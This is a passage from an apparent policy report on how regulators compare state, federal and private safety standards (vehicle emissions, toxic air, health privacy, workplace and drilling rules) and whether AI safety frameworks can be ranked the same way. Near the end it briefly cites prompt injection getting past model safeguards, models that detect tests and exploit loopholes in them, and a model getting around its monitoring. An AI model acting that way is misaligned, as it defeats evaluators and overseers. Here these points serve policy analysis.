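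EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026 and two in July. On 2 September, Judge Beryl Howell granted California a preliminary injunction in a separate case about the June group. The Congressional Review Act covers only rules of general applicability, and EPA had repeatedly said the waivers were not such rules. The administration appealed on 15 September (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules to Congress*). Senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling on 4 November. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to use the fast procedure on the 2026 group, according to Shepardson (2026), *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*.

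These disputes concern whether a waiver is a rule and whether courts can review what EPA sends to Congress. To repeal the waivers, Congress did not have to find that California's standards were less protective than the federal ones.

### State rules on toxic air pollution

EPA also sets national standards for hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene, under section 112 of the Clean Air Act. Many states already had their own programs when Congress expanded that section in 1990. EPA acknowledged in the preamble to its first rule on the subject that those programs could be stricter than the federal standards, equivalent to them, or weaker. Section 112(l) allows EPA to approve a state's alternative if the state demonstrates that the alternative is no less stringent than the federal standard.

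eCFR's *Approval of State Programs and Delegation of Federal Authorities*, the government's online edition of 40 CFR Part 63, Subpart E, sets out the procedures. A state can simply take over a federal standard without changing it, which requires no comparison of strictness. It can also adjust a federal rule, substitute its own rule, put alternative terms in a factory's permit, or seek approval for a whole program. Programs to prevent accidental releases have to meet additional criteria.

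The test for adjustments is the most explicit. According to eCFR, the state must show that each change, taken individually, passes four checks:

- **Applicability:** the rule is "unequivocally no less stringent" about which sources it covers.
- **Level of control:** the same is true of the control it requires at each affected source and emission point.
- **Compliance and enforcement:** the same is true of these measures, again at each source and emission point.
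- **Timing:** every affected source must comply at least as early as under the federal rule.

If a state adjusts a toxic-air rule by halving an emission limit but giving factories an extra year to meet it, the rule fails the check on timing, even though it might prevent far more pollution over ten years. A gain on one check does not make up for a loss on another. California, by contrast, could argue that a similar exchange between car standards was protective in the aggregate.

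Some toxic-air rules set no emission limit and instead require a work practice, such as keeping solvent containers closed or inspecting valves for leaks. These rules resemble the process-based requirements in AI frameworks, although they usually prescribe a particular physical task and not just a plan.

Adding a work practice is one of the adjustments EPA's rule expressly allows. If the state leaves the rest of the federal rule unchanged, the comparison is easy, because every factory that complies with the state's version also complies with the federal one.

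Replacing one practice with another is harder. EPA's definition of alternative requirements lists work practices as a separate item alongside applicability, levels of control, enforcement, testing and monitoring, and compliance dates. Even without a numerical limit, a reviewer can therefore compare much of a work-practice rule by checking which equipment it covers, what workers must do, what records show they did it, and when the duty begins.

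In a hypothetical example, a federal rule requires monthly inspections of every valve in a plant. A state rule that requires weekly inspections of the same valves, with the same repairs and records, is clearly no less stringent. If the state instead requires inspections four times a year but makes the plant install better seals, the reviewer can't rank the two rules by inspection frequency alone. An engineer would have to estimate how much pollution escapes under each. The estimate might be rough, since regulators often require work practices when emissions are hard to measure, but both rules have the same purpose and the engineer knows what to estimate.

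After state and local agencies asked EPA to reconsider its procedures, EPA's *Hazardous Air Pollutants Amendments to the Approval of State Programs and Delegation* (2000) gave them more ways to demonstrate equivalence and a faster approval process. Alternatives still had to be no less stringent.

The permit option has been used for a single factory, a pulp mill in Prattville, Alabama. EPA allowed the state to write alternative terms for the mill, provided that they were no less stringent than the federal standard for such mills. The federal requirement continued to apply until EPA approved the terms. If EPA later withdraws its approval of a state's substitute, the federal standard remains enforceable.

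### The health-privacy definition

Unlike the AI statutes, a federal regulation on health privacy defines "more stringent". The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote this regulation, the Privacy Rule, under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The rule limits how hospitals, insurers and others may use medical information, and gives patients rights over their records. It normally overrides contrary state laws, but not state privacy provisions that are more stringent.

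Under 45 CFR 160.202, in eCFR's *Preemption of State Law*, a state provision is contrary to the federal rule if an organization can't comply with both, or if the provision obstructs the federal law's purposes. A hospital can often comply with both, and then it doesn't need to know which is stricter.

If they do conflict, the state provision counts as more stringent when it meets "one or more" of the six criteria in the definition, which the law firm Bricker Graydon reproduces in *HIPAA Regulations*.

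| Subject | A state provision is more stringent if it |
|---|---|
| Use or disclosure of information | Forbids or restricts something the federal rule would permit |
| Access and correction | Gives patients greater rights over their records |
| Information for patients | Tells them more about uses, disclosures, rights and remedies |
| Permission from patients | Narrows the permission, adds protections or reduces the pressure to give it |
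| Record-keeping | Requires more detail or a longer period |
| Any other matter | Gives the patient greater privacy protection |

The definition compares one provision with another, so a state law doesn't have to be stricter as a whole. If a state has a stronger rule on disclosure and a weaker one on access, the disclosure rule stays in force even if the federal rule overrides the one on access.

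Whether a rule counts as stricter depends on how it affects the patient. A stricter rule on disclosure usually keeps more information inside the hospital, whereas a stricter rule on access releases more to the patient. HHS's *How do I know if a state law is "more stringent"* gives the example of a state law that lets people see their medical records sooner. Someone who took "stringent" to mean only "less disclosure" would rank that law as less stringent. For the same reason, a state law that restricts what is disclosed to the patient doesn't qualify under the first criterion, and neither does one that keeps information from HHS when it is checking compliance.

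The definition leaves some cases unclear. Suppose a state's consent form expires sooner than the federal one but explains less about how a hospital will use patients' information. If a court treats the form as a single provision, the form meets one criterion but not another. The phrase "one or more" suggests that it would still qualify as more stringent, although patients might be worse off overall. A court could avoid this result by treating the expiry date and the explanation as separate provisions.

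HHS has stated that it will not determine whether a state law is more stringent than the federal rule, because the exception for more stringent laws applies automatically. For instance, if a state protects the records of HIV patients more strictly than the federal rule does, the state law prevails without anyone applying to HHS. A hospital's lawyers therefore have to make the first judgment about stringency, and a court may later disagree. HHS does decide on some other exceptions, such as whether a state law is necessary to prevent health care fraud.

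### Using these tests for AI

The older tests are easier to apply when both sets of rules have the same aim, officials can measure both in the same units, the benchmark doesn't change during the comparison, and someone has the authority to decide. The table lists these tests alongside some of the AI comparisons.

| Comparison | Common aim | Common units | Fixed yardstick | Named decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
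| State workplace safety programs | Yes | Weak; mostly counts of activities | No; the federal program keeps changing | OSHA |
| California's car standards | Yes | Grams per mile, but no set weights | Yes, the applicable federal limits | California, with limited EPA review |
| State toxic-air rules | Yes | Emissions, where anyone can measure or estimate them | Yes, the federal rule | EPA |
| State health-privacy provisions | Yes, protecting the patient | Few, but a clear direction | Yes, the federal provision | None in advance |
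| Federal and state AI incident reporting | Mostly | Hours or days | Yes, the state's reporting rules | A state agency |
| Catastrophic-risk clause in Illinois | Yes | None | Partly; developers choose their thresholds | A state agency |
| Colorado's repealed AI Act | Often not | Few apart from deadlines | Yes, the Act's duties | The attorney general, then a court |
| NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | In part | None | No; organizations choose much of the content | None |

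Incident reporting comes closest to having all four features, and the toxic-air checks would suit it well. The 48-hour federal rule in the earlier Illinois example would fail the applicability check, despite its faster deadline, because it covered only deaths and injuries. Officials would have less discretion but would have to reject some federal rules that were better overall.

The health-privacy definition would have suited Colorado's duties to consumers. An official could have judged each duty by whether it gave the loan applicant earlier notice, fuller reasons or a wider right to appeal. The definition would have been less helpful for the internal risk program, because an applicant has no obvious reason to prefer a program with more frequent audits to one with better-trained staff unless someone knows which prevents more wrongful rejections.

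With frontier safety frameworks, it can be unclear even whether a change makes a rule stricter or looser. A duty to publish more about a model's safeguards lets outsiders check them, but it may also help someone get around them. Both effects concern the same public, so identifying whom the rule protects doesn't settle which version is stricter.

A legislature could copy the words "in the aggregate" and let a framework offset weaker protection against cyberattacks with stronger protection against biological weapons. An official would then have to judge how much extra protection against one makes up for less protection against the other. California had two emission limits in grams per mile and knowledge of its own air to work with, but most AI frameworks don't state how much risk remains after a company has followed them, so the official would have nothing comparable to weigh.

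Even a precise standard for comparison can change. Because Colorado referred to the latest version of NIST's framework, its standard would have changed with each revision, much as state safety programs have to keep up with changes to OSHA's standards. Citing a specific version would avoid this but could leave a company following guidance that NIST had since corrected.

The phrase "at least as effective" might appeal to a legislature that cares more about harm than paperwork. To apply it, officials would first need to know how much harm the AI statute itself prevented. OSHA had no such figure for its own program after nearly 40 years.

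## Whether process-based rules reduce harm

If an official can't rank two frameworks by their text, they could try to rank them by how many people are injured, poisoned or wrongly refused a loan under each. OSHA couldn't tell whether its own inspections left fewer people injured. But researchers have measured the effects of several process-based rules in workplace safety and pollution control.

### What an outcome comparison needs

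Suppose a regulator wants to know whether lenders that follow framework A wrongly reject fewer applicants than lenders that follow framework B. The regulator needs to count harm the same way at every lender. It can't rely on the number of mistakes that lenders discover, because a careful lender discovers more of its mistakes and could look worse than a careless one.

The regulator also needs a comparison group. If wrongful rejections fall by 10% after lenders adopt A, but also fall by 10% at similar lenders that did not adopt it, A probably made no difference.

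Finally, it needs enough events to tell a real difference from luck. In the simplest statistical model, events occur independently and at a steady rate. The number of organizations needed in each group for a one-year comparison is then roughly

*n* ≈ 8(*r*₁ + *r*₂) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the yearly events per organization in the two groups. A comparison of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance. If factories average five injuries a year without a rule and four with it, 72 factories in each group are enough. If injuries are a hundred times rarer, each group needs 7,200. Real factories differ from one another, so the true numbers are higher.

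### Why regulators choose process-based rules

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when regulators have good reason to use process-based rules, which it calls management-based. Requiring a particular technology works well when firms are alike and their methods change slowly, and requiring a particular result works well when the regulator can measure results cheaply. When firms vary and results are hard to measure, neither approach works well, and the best option may be to require firms to study their own risks and plan for them.

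Meat processing is one of their examples. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but they cover few samples, and plants sometimes have to ship meat before the results arrive. The plants also make products as different as ground beef and meat-topped pizza. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore issued rules requiring each plant to find the points where contamination could occur, set its own limits there, monitor them and correct any failures. This system is called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP).

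AI meets both conditions, since one framework may cover a bank's credit model and a hospital's tool for sorting scans, and the risks of both are hard to measure. These conditions also make process-based rules hard to evaluate. If a regulator can't measure harm well enough to set a limit, researchers will usually struggle to measure it too. It is also hard to find a similar group for comparison when firms vary widely. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from unusual cases in which someone was already counting the harm, such as workplace injuries or releases of toxic chemicals.

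Coglianese and Lazer also model why a firm might plan badly or ignore its plan. In their model, *C* is the cost of planning and *E*(*M*) is the payoff the firm expects from carrying out what it finds. Without regulation, the firm plans if *E*(*M*) is greater than *C*. For example, if planning has a 10% chance of uncovering a change that saves $1 million and otherwise uncovers nothing worth doing, *E*(*M*) is $100,000.

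Now suppose the regulator forces firms to carry out any measure they discover that would benefit the public, and there is also a 10% chance of discovering one that costs the firm $2 million. The expected payoff becomes

0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

and the firm does better by not looking. The regulator must then require the planning as well, and check that it is honest, because a firm can still leave an expensive hazard out of its plan. Anthropic's old promise to pause may have created a similar incentive.

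Early inspections under HACCP found many poor plans. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44 and incomplete hazard analyses at 42. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates seafood, visited fish processors only once a year and usually examined one product line. About half the time that line was not running, so the inspector could review only the paperwork.

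Early results from process-based programs still looked encouraging. Coglianese and Lazer, who collected the figures in this table, warn that the figures do not control for other causes.

| Program | Reported change | Why the cause is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| HACCP for meat and poultry | Salmonella in samples fell by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product | No comparison with similar plants outside the program |
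| HACCP as a whole | Illness from seven foodborne bacteria fell by 23% from 1996 to 2001 | Other changes in food handling could have contributed |
| Federal rules on chemical accidents | Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% from 1987 to 1997 | OSHA's rule dates from 1992, halfway through the period |
| Massachusetts law on planning to use fewer toxic chemicals | Use fell by 41% and emissions by 87% from 1990 to 1999 | Many New England states without such a program also beat the national average |

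### State planning laws and toxic releases

The Massachusetts law requires firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to carry out their plans. Its premise is that some firms will find changes that save them money. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

Fourteen states adopted planning laws of this kind in the 1990s, so plants in states without them can serve as a comparison group. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants nationwide. Plants subject to the laws reduced their total toxic releases by more pounds than other plants did. They were also more likely to engage in source reduction, which means producing less pollution instead of treating it afterwards.

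This is probably the best evidence that requiring firms to plan can reduce harm. The laws applied to plants whether or not their managers cared about pollution, so cleaner firms volunteering can't explain the result. But states chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may already have been on course to improve faster than the others.

The explanation is also plausible because source reduction seems to work. According to *The impact of pollution prevention* (2015), the average project reduced releases of the chemicals it targeted by 9 to 16% in its first year.

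The measure of harm is weaker than the comparison group. It counts total pounds released without adjusting for how toxic each chemical is, and it relies on plants to report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant may report more pollution because it has started measuring it properly.

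### California's injury prevention rule

Since 1991 California has required every employer to have an injury and illness prevention program. The employer must look for hazards and correct them, train workers, and investigate the causes of injuries. AI frameworks require similar steps of companies. California's inspectors must check the employer's program at every workplace safety inspection, according to RAND, a nonprofit research organization that evaluated the rule in 2012.

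*Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (Medical Xpress, 2012) describes a RAND study that compared injury rates before and after inspections in manufacturing, transportation, utilities, wholesale trade and health care. In about 5% of inspections, the inspector looked beyond the employer's written safety program and cited a specific failure, such as not training workers or not correcting hazards. Injuries at those workplaces fell by more than 20% over the next two years, or about one injury a year for every 100 employees. In another 20% of inspections, the inspector cited only the lack of a written program, for which the average penalty was $150. RAND found no evidence that injuries fell at those workplaces.

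John Mendeloff, who led the evaluation, told Insurance Journal (2012) that employers with a written program did not have lower injury rates than those without one. Employers that had committed the specific violations did have higher rates.

Some of the fall of more than 20% may not be due to the rule. Some inspections follow accidents, so some workplaces had probably just had an unusually bad period and would have improved anyway. But that does not easily explain why the improvement appeared after one kind of citation and not the other. Mendeloff attributes the rule's limited effect to inspectors often checking only the document.

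RAND found no evidence that California's workplace death rate fell after the rule took effect. That isn't surprising, because a 20% improvement at 5% of inspected workplaces is only a 1% improvement across all inspected workplaces, and most workplaces are not inspected in a given year. Employers didn't seem to be learning about the rule from one another, since inspectors found violations on first inspections as often in 2007 as in 1993.

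Inspectors may still be checking only employers' written prevention programs. The California State Auditor's *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* (2025) reviewed 60 case files from 2019 to 2024 and found that inspectors did not consistently document effective reviews of those programs. The agency had a 32% vacancy rate in 2024.

The text of California's rule stayed the same, but its measured effect ranged from no reduction in injuries to a reduction of a fifth, depending on what the inspector did. Any ranking of frameworks by results would therefore have to include how each one is enforced. The same AI framework could prevent much harm in a state with enough inspectors and hardly any in a state that only collects documents.

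### Firms that choose to join

ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework are voluntary, so the companies that follow them may differ from those that don't. The chemical industry has the longest record on this problem. In 1989 members of its American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and other matters. Initially there were no outside checks or explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

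Federal data on 3,606 chemical facilities allow a comparison between members of the program and other firms from 1987 to 1996. The best comparison weights each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and adjusts for each facility's size and products. Members did not improve faster than nonmembers, and by some calculations they improved more slowly. Without this comparison, the program might have seemed successful, because the industry's weighted emissions fell by almost half over the period.

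Firms that already polluted more than their size and products would predict were also more likely to be members, perhaps because they had more to gain from the program's good reputation. Comparing each firm with its own past, which removes fixed differences between firms, shows no clear effect of membership in either direction.

Responsible Care may have raised expectations for the whole industry, which would have hidden its effect by leading nonmembers to improve too. The industry did improve faster after 1990, but many other things also changed. Later evidence is also unfavorable to the program. In some comparisons, members' plants increased the toxicity of their air pollution by 7 to 9% relative to similar plants. Outside certification, introduced in 2005, did not measurably speed up members' progress.

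The industry still publishes before-and-after figures. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, among other improvements. Without the same figures for nonmembers, a reader can't tell how much of the improvement the program caused.

Voluntary safety programs give slightly better results, at least for firms that carry out what the programs require. In *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, enrollment was only weakly and inconsistently associated with injury rates, but firms that completed their action plans had up to 14% fewer injuries that kept people off work, excluding COVID-19 cases. In *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (2010), injury rates fell no more among participants than among other firms, but they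 did fall at firms that trained their safety committees as the program required.

Firms that complete their plans may be better managed in general and might have reduced injuries without the program, so we can't conclude that these programs work when firms follow them. The first program may also have changed how firms handled claims. If an employer gives an injured worker lighter duties instead of time off, the number of lost-time injuries falls even though just as many people get hurt.

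The same difficulty would affect a comparison of AI companies with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Careful companies may seek certification because they already meet most of the standard, while companies with a poor record may seek it to reassure customers. These biases would distort the comparison in opposite directions, and incident counts alone wouldn't be enough to tell which was stronger.

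Coglianese and Nash weigh the environmental evidence as a whole in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. They conclude that such strategies can produce positive results, but that the results are probably too small or unreliable for these strategies to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

Even a clear positive result would not rank two frameworks, because all these studies compare having a program with not having one, or following it with neglecting it. If one study found that framework A reduces harm by 10%, give or take 6 points, and another found that B reduces it by 15%, also give or take 6, the difference would be 5 points. The margin of error on that difference would be about 8.5 points (√(6² + 6²)), so A might still be better. For the results to be comparable, both studies would also have to count the same harm among similar companies.

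### What is known about AI frameworks

A study like Bennear's could work for some AI frameworks. Banks and employers make many automated decisions, so there would be enough events to study. If some states adopted a requirement and others did not, researchers would also have a comparison group. They would still need a reliable way to count wrongful decisions and records of which companies followed which framework.

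Frontier safety frameworks are harder to study because only about a dozen companies have one, and most of the frameworks are recent. Developers without one, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, would make a poor comparison group because their models and customers also differ from those of the companies with frameworks.

Most of the evidence concerns individual safeguards. In November 2025 Bengio and colleagues attributed the gaps in it partly to how quickly developers release new models, which makes it difficult for researchers to test safeguards under realistic conditions and collect systematic data. Attackers also change their methods, so a result for one year's models may not hold for the next year's.

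In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature" and noted their limited quantitative benchmarks.

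### Rare catastrophes and substitute measures

We can't compare frontier safety frameworks by counting the catastrophes they are meant to prevent. Suppose each company under framework A has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and each company under framework B has half that chance. By the earlier formula, the comparison would need about 4,800 company-years of data from each group. With 12 companies in each group, collecting that data would take 400 years, and about 70 catastrophes would happen across both groups in that time.

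A short clean record doesn't prove much either, because it can rule out only very high risks. If 12 companies each had an 8% chance of a catastrophe every year, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of them had one in three years, or 36 company-years (0.92³⁶ ≈ 0.05).

Researchers can instead count near misses, such as a model that gets around its monitoring without hurting anyone, because these are more common than catastrophes. The new state laws require incident reports that will include some of them. But a company with better monitoring will detect more near misses, so a rise in reports could mean either that its models have become more dangerous or that it has started monitoring them more closely. Near misses are also useful only if they have the same causes as catastrophes. They may be more useful for learning what went wrong than for ranking companies.

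Auditors can assess a company without waiting for harm to occur. In California, having a document did not predict injuries, which suggests that auditors should examine what a company does. For instance, they could check whether staff acted on a failed test rather than whether the company had a testing policy. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that private auditors have an incentive to be lenient with the clients who pay them, and certification made no measurable difference to Responsible Care. An audit can also show that a company follows its framework without showing that the framework prevents harm.

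Tests of safeguards come closer to measuring protection. An evaluator can try the same attacks on several companies' models and compare success rates based on many attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that, for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers with ten tries could still succeed about half the time with prompt injection, which means feeding a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. If the tries were independent, each would have had about a 7% chance of success (1 − 0.5^0.1), so a safeguard that stops about 93% of single attempts can still fail about half the time against an attacker with ten tries.

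Engineers could estimate the chance of a rare disaster by combining the failure rates of individual safeguards. Many developers use several layers of protection, including training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its outputs and monitoring its use. If each of three layers fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if every failure comes from a trick that defeats all three layers, they fail together one time in ten. The estimate depends mostly on how often the layers fail together, which is much harder to measure than how often each one fails.

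Test results may also be misleading, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. A safeguard against outside attackers is easier to test than a model's own good behavior, since the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

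A regulator could still require companies under both A and B to undergo the same tests and compare the results. The tests would measure the companies' safeguards more directly than they would measure the frameworks, because a company can do more or less than its framework requires. With only a dozen companies to compare, one unusually careful company could also make its framework look better than it is.

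## What happened when regulators adopted private standards

American regulators have given private standards legal force for more than fifty years. Some of these adoptions raised the level of protection, while others kept it fixed for decades. Much depended on whether anyone compared the private standard with an alternative, and on how easily the regulator could later revise its decision.

### The workplace rules of 1971

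The law that created OSHA required the agency to adopt existing national consensus standards within two years, without the usual public comment. Private bodies had written most of these standards. The law also included a test for ranking conflicting standards, which required OSHA to choose the more protective one. OSHA could reject any standard that would not make workers safer.

OSHA adopted its first package of private standards about a month after the law took effect, too soon to have compared many of them. *Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit 1990) describes how the agency enforced private rules almost indiscriminately, for everything from toilet seats to stepladders, without separating the useful ones from those that were practically defunct. In 1978 OSHA revoked 982 of its original rules after concluding that they were irrelevant to safety. A ranking by number of requirements would have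 placed the 1971 rulebook above the later one, although the extra rules did not improve safety and damaged the agency's reputation.

The limits on chemicals in workplace air mattered far more, and OSHA found them much harder to change. In 1971 it adopted limits for about 400 substances, nearly all from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists. Government health officials founded the conference, but it is a private organization. Its limits are levels at which its committee believes nearly all workers can work day after day without harm.

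Adopting the list raised protection at first, because earlier federal limits had applied mainly to government contractors. But OSHA needed a new rule to change any limit, and a health rule took almost three years on average. Between 1971 and 1984 only 11 of its new rules set exposure levels. In 1989 it tried to update hundreds of limits at once, again relying on the conference's list. A federal appeals court struck down the update in 1992 because OSHA had not justified each limit separately. Most of the 1971 limits were still in force more than fifty years after their adoption.

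Asbestos was an exception. OSHA made separate rules for it and cut the limit from 12 fibers per cubic centimeter of air in 1971 to 0.1 in 1994. The conference's asbestos limit had been a poor starting point. Egilman and Reinert write in *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value* that it was already known to be inadequate when the conference first proposed it.

Critics have also questioned how the conference chose its other limits. *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988) found that unpublished company communications were important in setting the limits for 104 substances, about a sixth of the list. For 15 of them, the conference's documentation cited nothing else. *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists* (Castleman and Ziem, 1994) quoted a 1966 memo in which the chemical company Du Pont urged staff to report data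 that the conference could use, particularly where Du Pont thought a limit was "too low". The memo shows that Du Pont hoped to loosen some limits, but not that it succeeded.

The conference has responded to such criticism by saying that its limits are guidelines for trained hygienists, not sharp lines between safe and dangerous air, and that governments should not turn them into law without doing their own analysis. This is a fair objection to what OSHA did in 1971, but it doesn't settle whether the limits protect workers, even as guidelines. Manufacturers may also have had the only data on some chemicals, so a committee that refused it might have had nothing to work with.

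Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, checked the limits against the human studies that the committee had cited in 1976. They found 158 sets of data that gave both an exposure and the share of people it harmed. Most of the studies at or below the limits showed some harm, and the limits followed the exposures measured in industry more closely than the harm. Roach and Rappaport concluded that many of the limits reflected what industry could already achieve.

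OSHA could instead have used the exposure limits recommended by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency. The two sets of limits are fairly easy to rank, because both give a concentration of the same chemical. For 59 substances in the 1989 update that had both limits, OSHA's was typically 2.5 times as high as the institute's, and in the most extreme case 1,000 times as high. OSHA also left out 42 substances for which the institute recommended a limit, solely because the private conference had none.

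### Four pairs of public and private standards

Cheit's book provides the most direct evidence on how private and public standards compare. He looked for hazards that both a private body and a federal agency had regulated, found four suitable pairs of standards, and conducted 72 interviews about how each standard came about.

He considered a standard reasonable only if there was credible evidence that it had more than trivial benefits and its cost did not greatly exceed them. "Too strict" in the table therefore means that a standard demanded more than its likely benefits justified. The private bodies are the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests products, and a gas-appliance committee working under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

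| Hazard | Private standard | Federal rule | Stricter side | Cheit's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust explosions in grain elevators | NFPA 61B | OSHA | Federal, on dust and on existing buildings | Private too lax, federal reasonable |
| Fires on airliners | NFPA 408 | Federal Aviation Administration | Private on extinguishers, federal on smoke detectors | Both too strict |
| Woodstoves | UL 1482 | Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Private on construction, federal on warning labels | Private reasonable, federal too strict |
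| Gas heaters without a chimney or vent | ANSI Z21.11.2 | CPSC | Federal on carbon monoxide, private on other hazards | Both reasonable |

In at least three of the pairs, each standard was stricter than the other on something, so neither could be ranked as more stringent overall. An airline could have carried every extinguisher that NFPA 408 called for and still broken the federal rule by having no smoke detectors. Cheit could still evaluate the standards because he asked whether each was worth its cost, not whether one was more stringent than the other.

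The grain elevator pair is the easiest to rank on the main hazard, dust explosions. Grain dust explodes when a spark ignites a dense cloud of it, and the first blast can shake more dust loose and set off larger ones. NFPA 61B concentrated on preventing sparks and put much of its advice on cleaning in a non-binding appendix. Because it applied almost entirely to new buildings, it affected at most a few percent of elevators. OSHA's rule required operators of existing elevators to remove dust once it reached a set level. However, the private standard was available much earlier. It appeared more than fifty years before OSHA considered writing a rule, and OSHA then took almost ten years.

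*Five Rules That Save Workers' Lives* (Feldman 2011), a chapter published by the advocacy group Public Citizen, credits OSHA's rule with a 95% reduction in deaths from dust explosions. But the figures in Cheit's book suggest that much of the decline came earlier. Explosions killed 87 people in 1976 and 1977 and two in 1986 and 1987, before the rule took effect in 1988. Cheit attributes part of the fall in explosions to lower grain sales. The rule may well have prevented later deaths, but a comparison with the late 1970s overstates its effect by including the earlier decline.

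CPSC improved the private standard for gas heaters mainly by setting a deadline. The heaters could fill a closed room with carbon monoxide, and CPSC estimated that they killed as many as 70 people a year, though manufacturers disputed that figure. A European company sold a sensor that turned the heater off when oxygen ran low. The private standard listed the sensor as an option, and later as a requirement that would begin once a suitable device was available. CPSC copied almost all the technical details, including a shutoff at 18% oxygen, and added a date for the requirement to take effect.

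CPSC's staff disagreed about the committee's 18% figure. The health specialists wanted it reconsidered, while the engineers feared that heaters with a higher shutoff would turn off for no reason. In tests, sensors set for 18% turned the heaters off at between 18.2% and 20.4%. Carbon monoxide averaged 37 parts per million, below OSHA's workplace limit of 50. One staff member favored 19% but thought that it would have meant a "five-year fight", so a stricter number could have delayed protection for years.

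The federal rule also risked weakening protection in some places, because it overrode bans on these heaters in many cities and states. Officials in Victorville, California, argued that a ban protected people better than a sensor did, and by mid-1983 CPSC had more than two dozen requests for exemptions. CPSC eventually revoked its rule. By then the sensor was standard equipment, and the private standard required it.

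In Cheit's view, the woodstove rule itself had little effect. But after CPSC proposed it, UL improved its warning labels and the share of stoves with private certification rose sharply. Comparing the two final texts would not have revealed this, because the improvements came from the threat of regulation.

Cheit judged two of the four private standards and two of the four federal ones reasonable. He had chosen private bodies with good reputations and excluded trade associations, which he considered the least likely to put the public first. His results therefore show what private standards can achieve at their best, but are weak evidence about standards that trade associations write.

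### Offshore drilling

Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), from the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, is probably the closest match to an AI risk framework among the standards that regulators have adopted. It calls for offshore oil companies to run a safety and environmental management program, but it doesn't set a limit on how likely a blowout may be. Under the program, companies analyze hazards, write operating procedures, train workers, investigate accidents and audit the program itself.

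The institute published RP 75 in 1993 but for years opposed federal efforts to make such programs compulsory. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. That autumn the Interior Department incorporated RP 75 into its regulations. The main change was that the standard became binding, so on paper, companies that already followed it had little more to do.

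The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, concluded that the American Petroleum Institute could not be a reliable standard-setter while it was also the industry's main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commissioners that the institute's safety standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", meaning something almost every operator could easily achieve. The Interior Department had often turned those standards into regulations, so the federal rules had the same weaknesses. For example, they contained no meaningful requirements for testing the cement that seals a well.

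The National Commission did not object to management programs as such, noting that Britain had adopted a similar approach almost two decades earlier and that many companies in the Gulf already used it in the North Sea. From 2004 to 2009, offshore deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. This suggests that regulation or working culture mattered, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of management programs. The death rate also includes ordinary accidents, which may have different causes from blowouts.

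The institute rejected the criticism. Van Ryan (2011), in *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*, quotes the institute's director Erik Milito, who accused the commissioners of "casting doubt on an entire industry" because of one incident and said the industry had already taken significant steps to improve safety. One disaster is weak evidence about a whole industry, but the commissioners also listed 79 incidents from 1996 to 2009 in which operators in the Gulf lost control of a well. The institute would also have had a conflict of interest even without the accident.

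Evidence from the companies involved shows that a management program that looks good on paper can reveal little about the risk of a catastrophe. BP, which operated the well, reported that its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75% since 1999. Five weeks before the explosion, reviewers surveyed the crew for the rig's owner, Transocean, and found the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management. In the same survey, 46% of the crew thought that some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

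The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, is a more encouraging example of a process standard, though the Navy wrote it itself. From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. It then began requiring evidence that designs, materials and repairs met its safety requirements. It also separated the managers responsible for cost and schedule from the people who approve designs and those who enforce safety. The National Commission reported in 2011 that no submarine certified under the program had been lost. Submarines changed in other ways too, so SUBSAFE may not fully explain the improvement.

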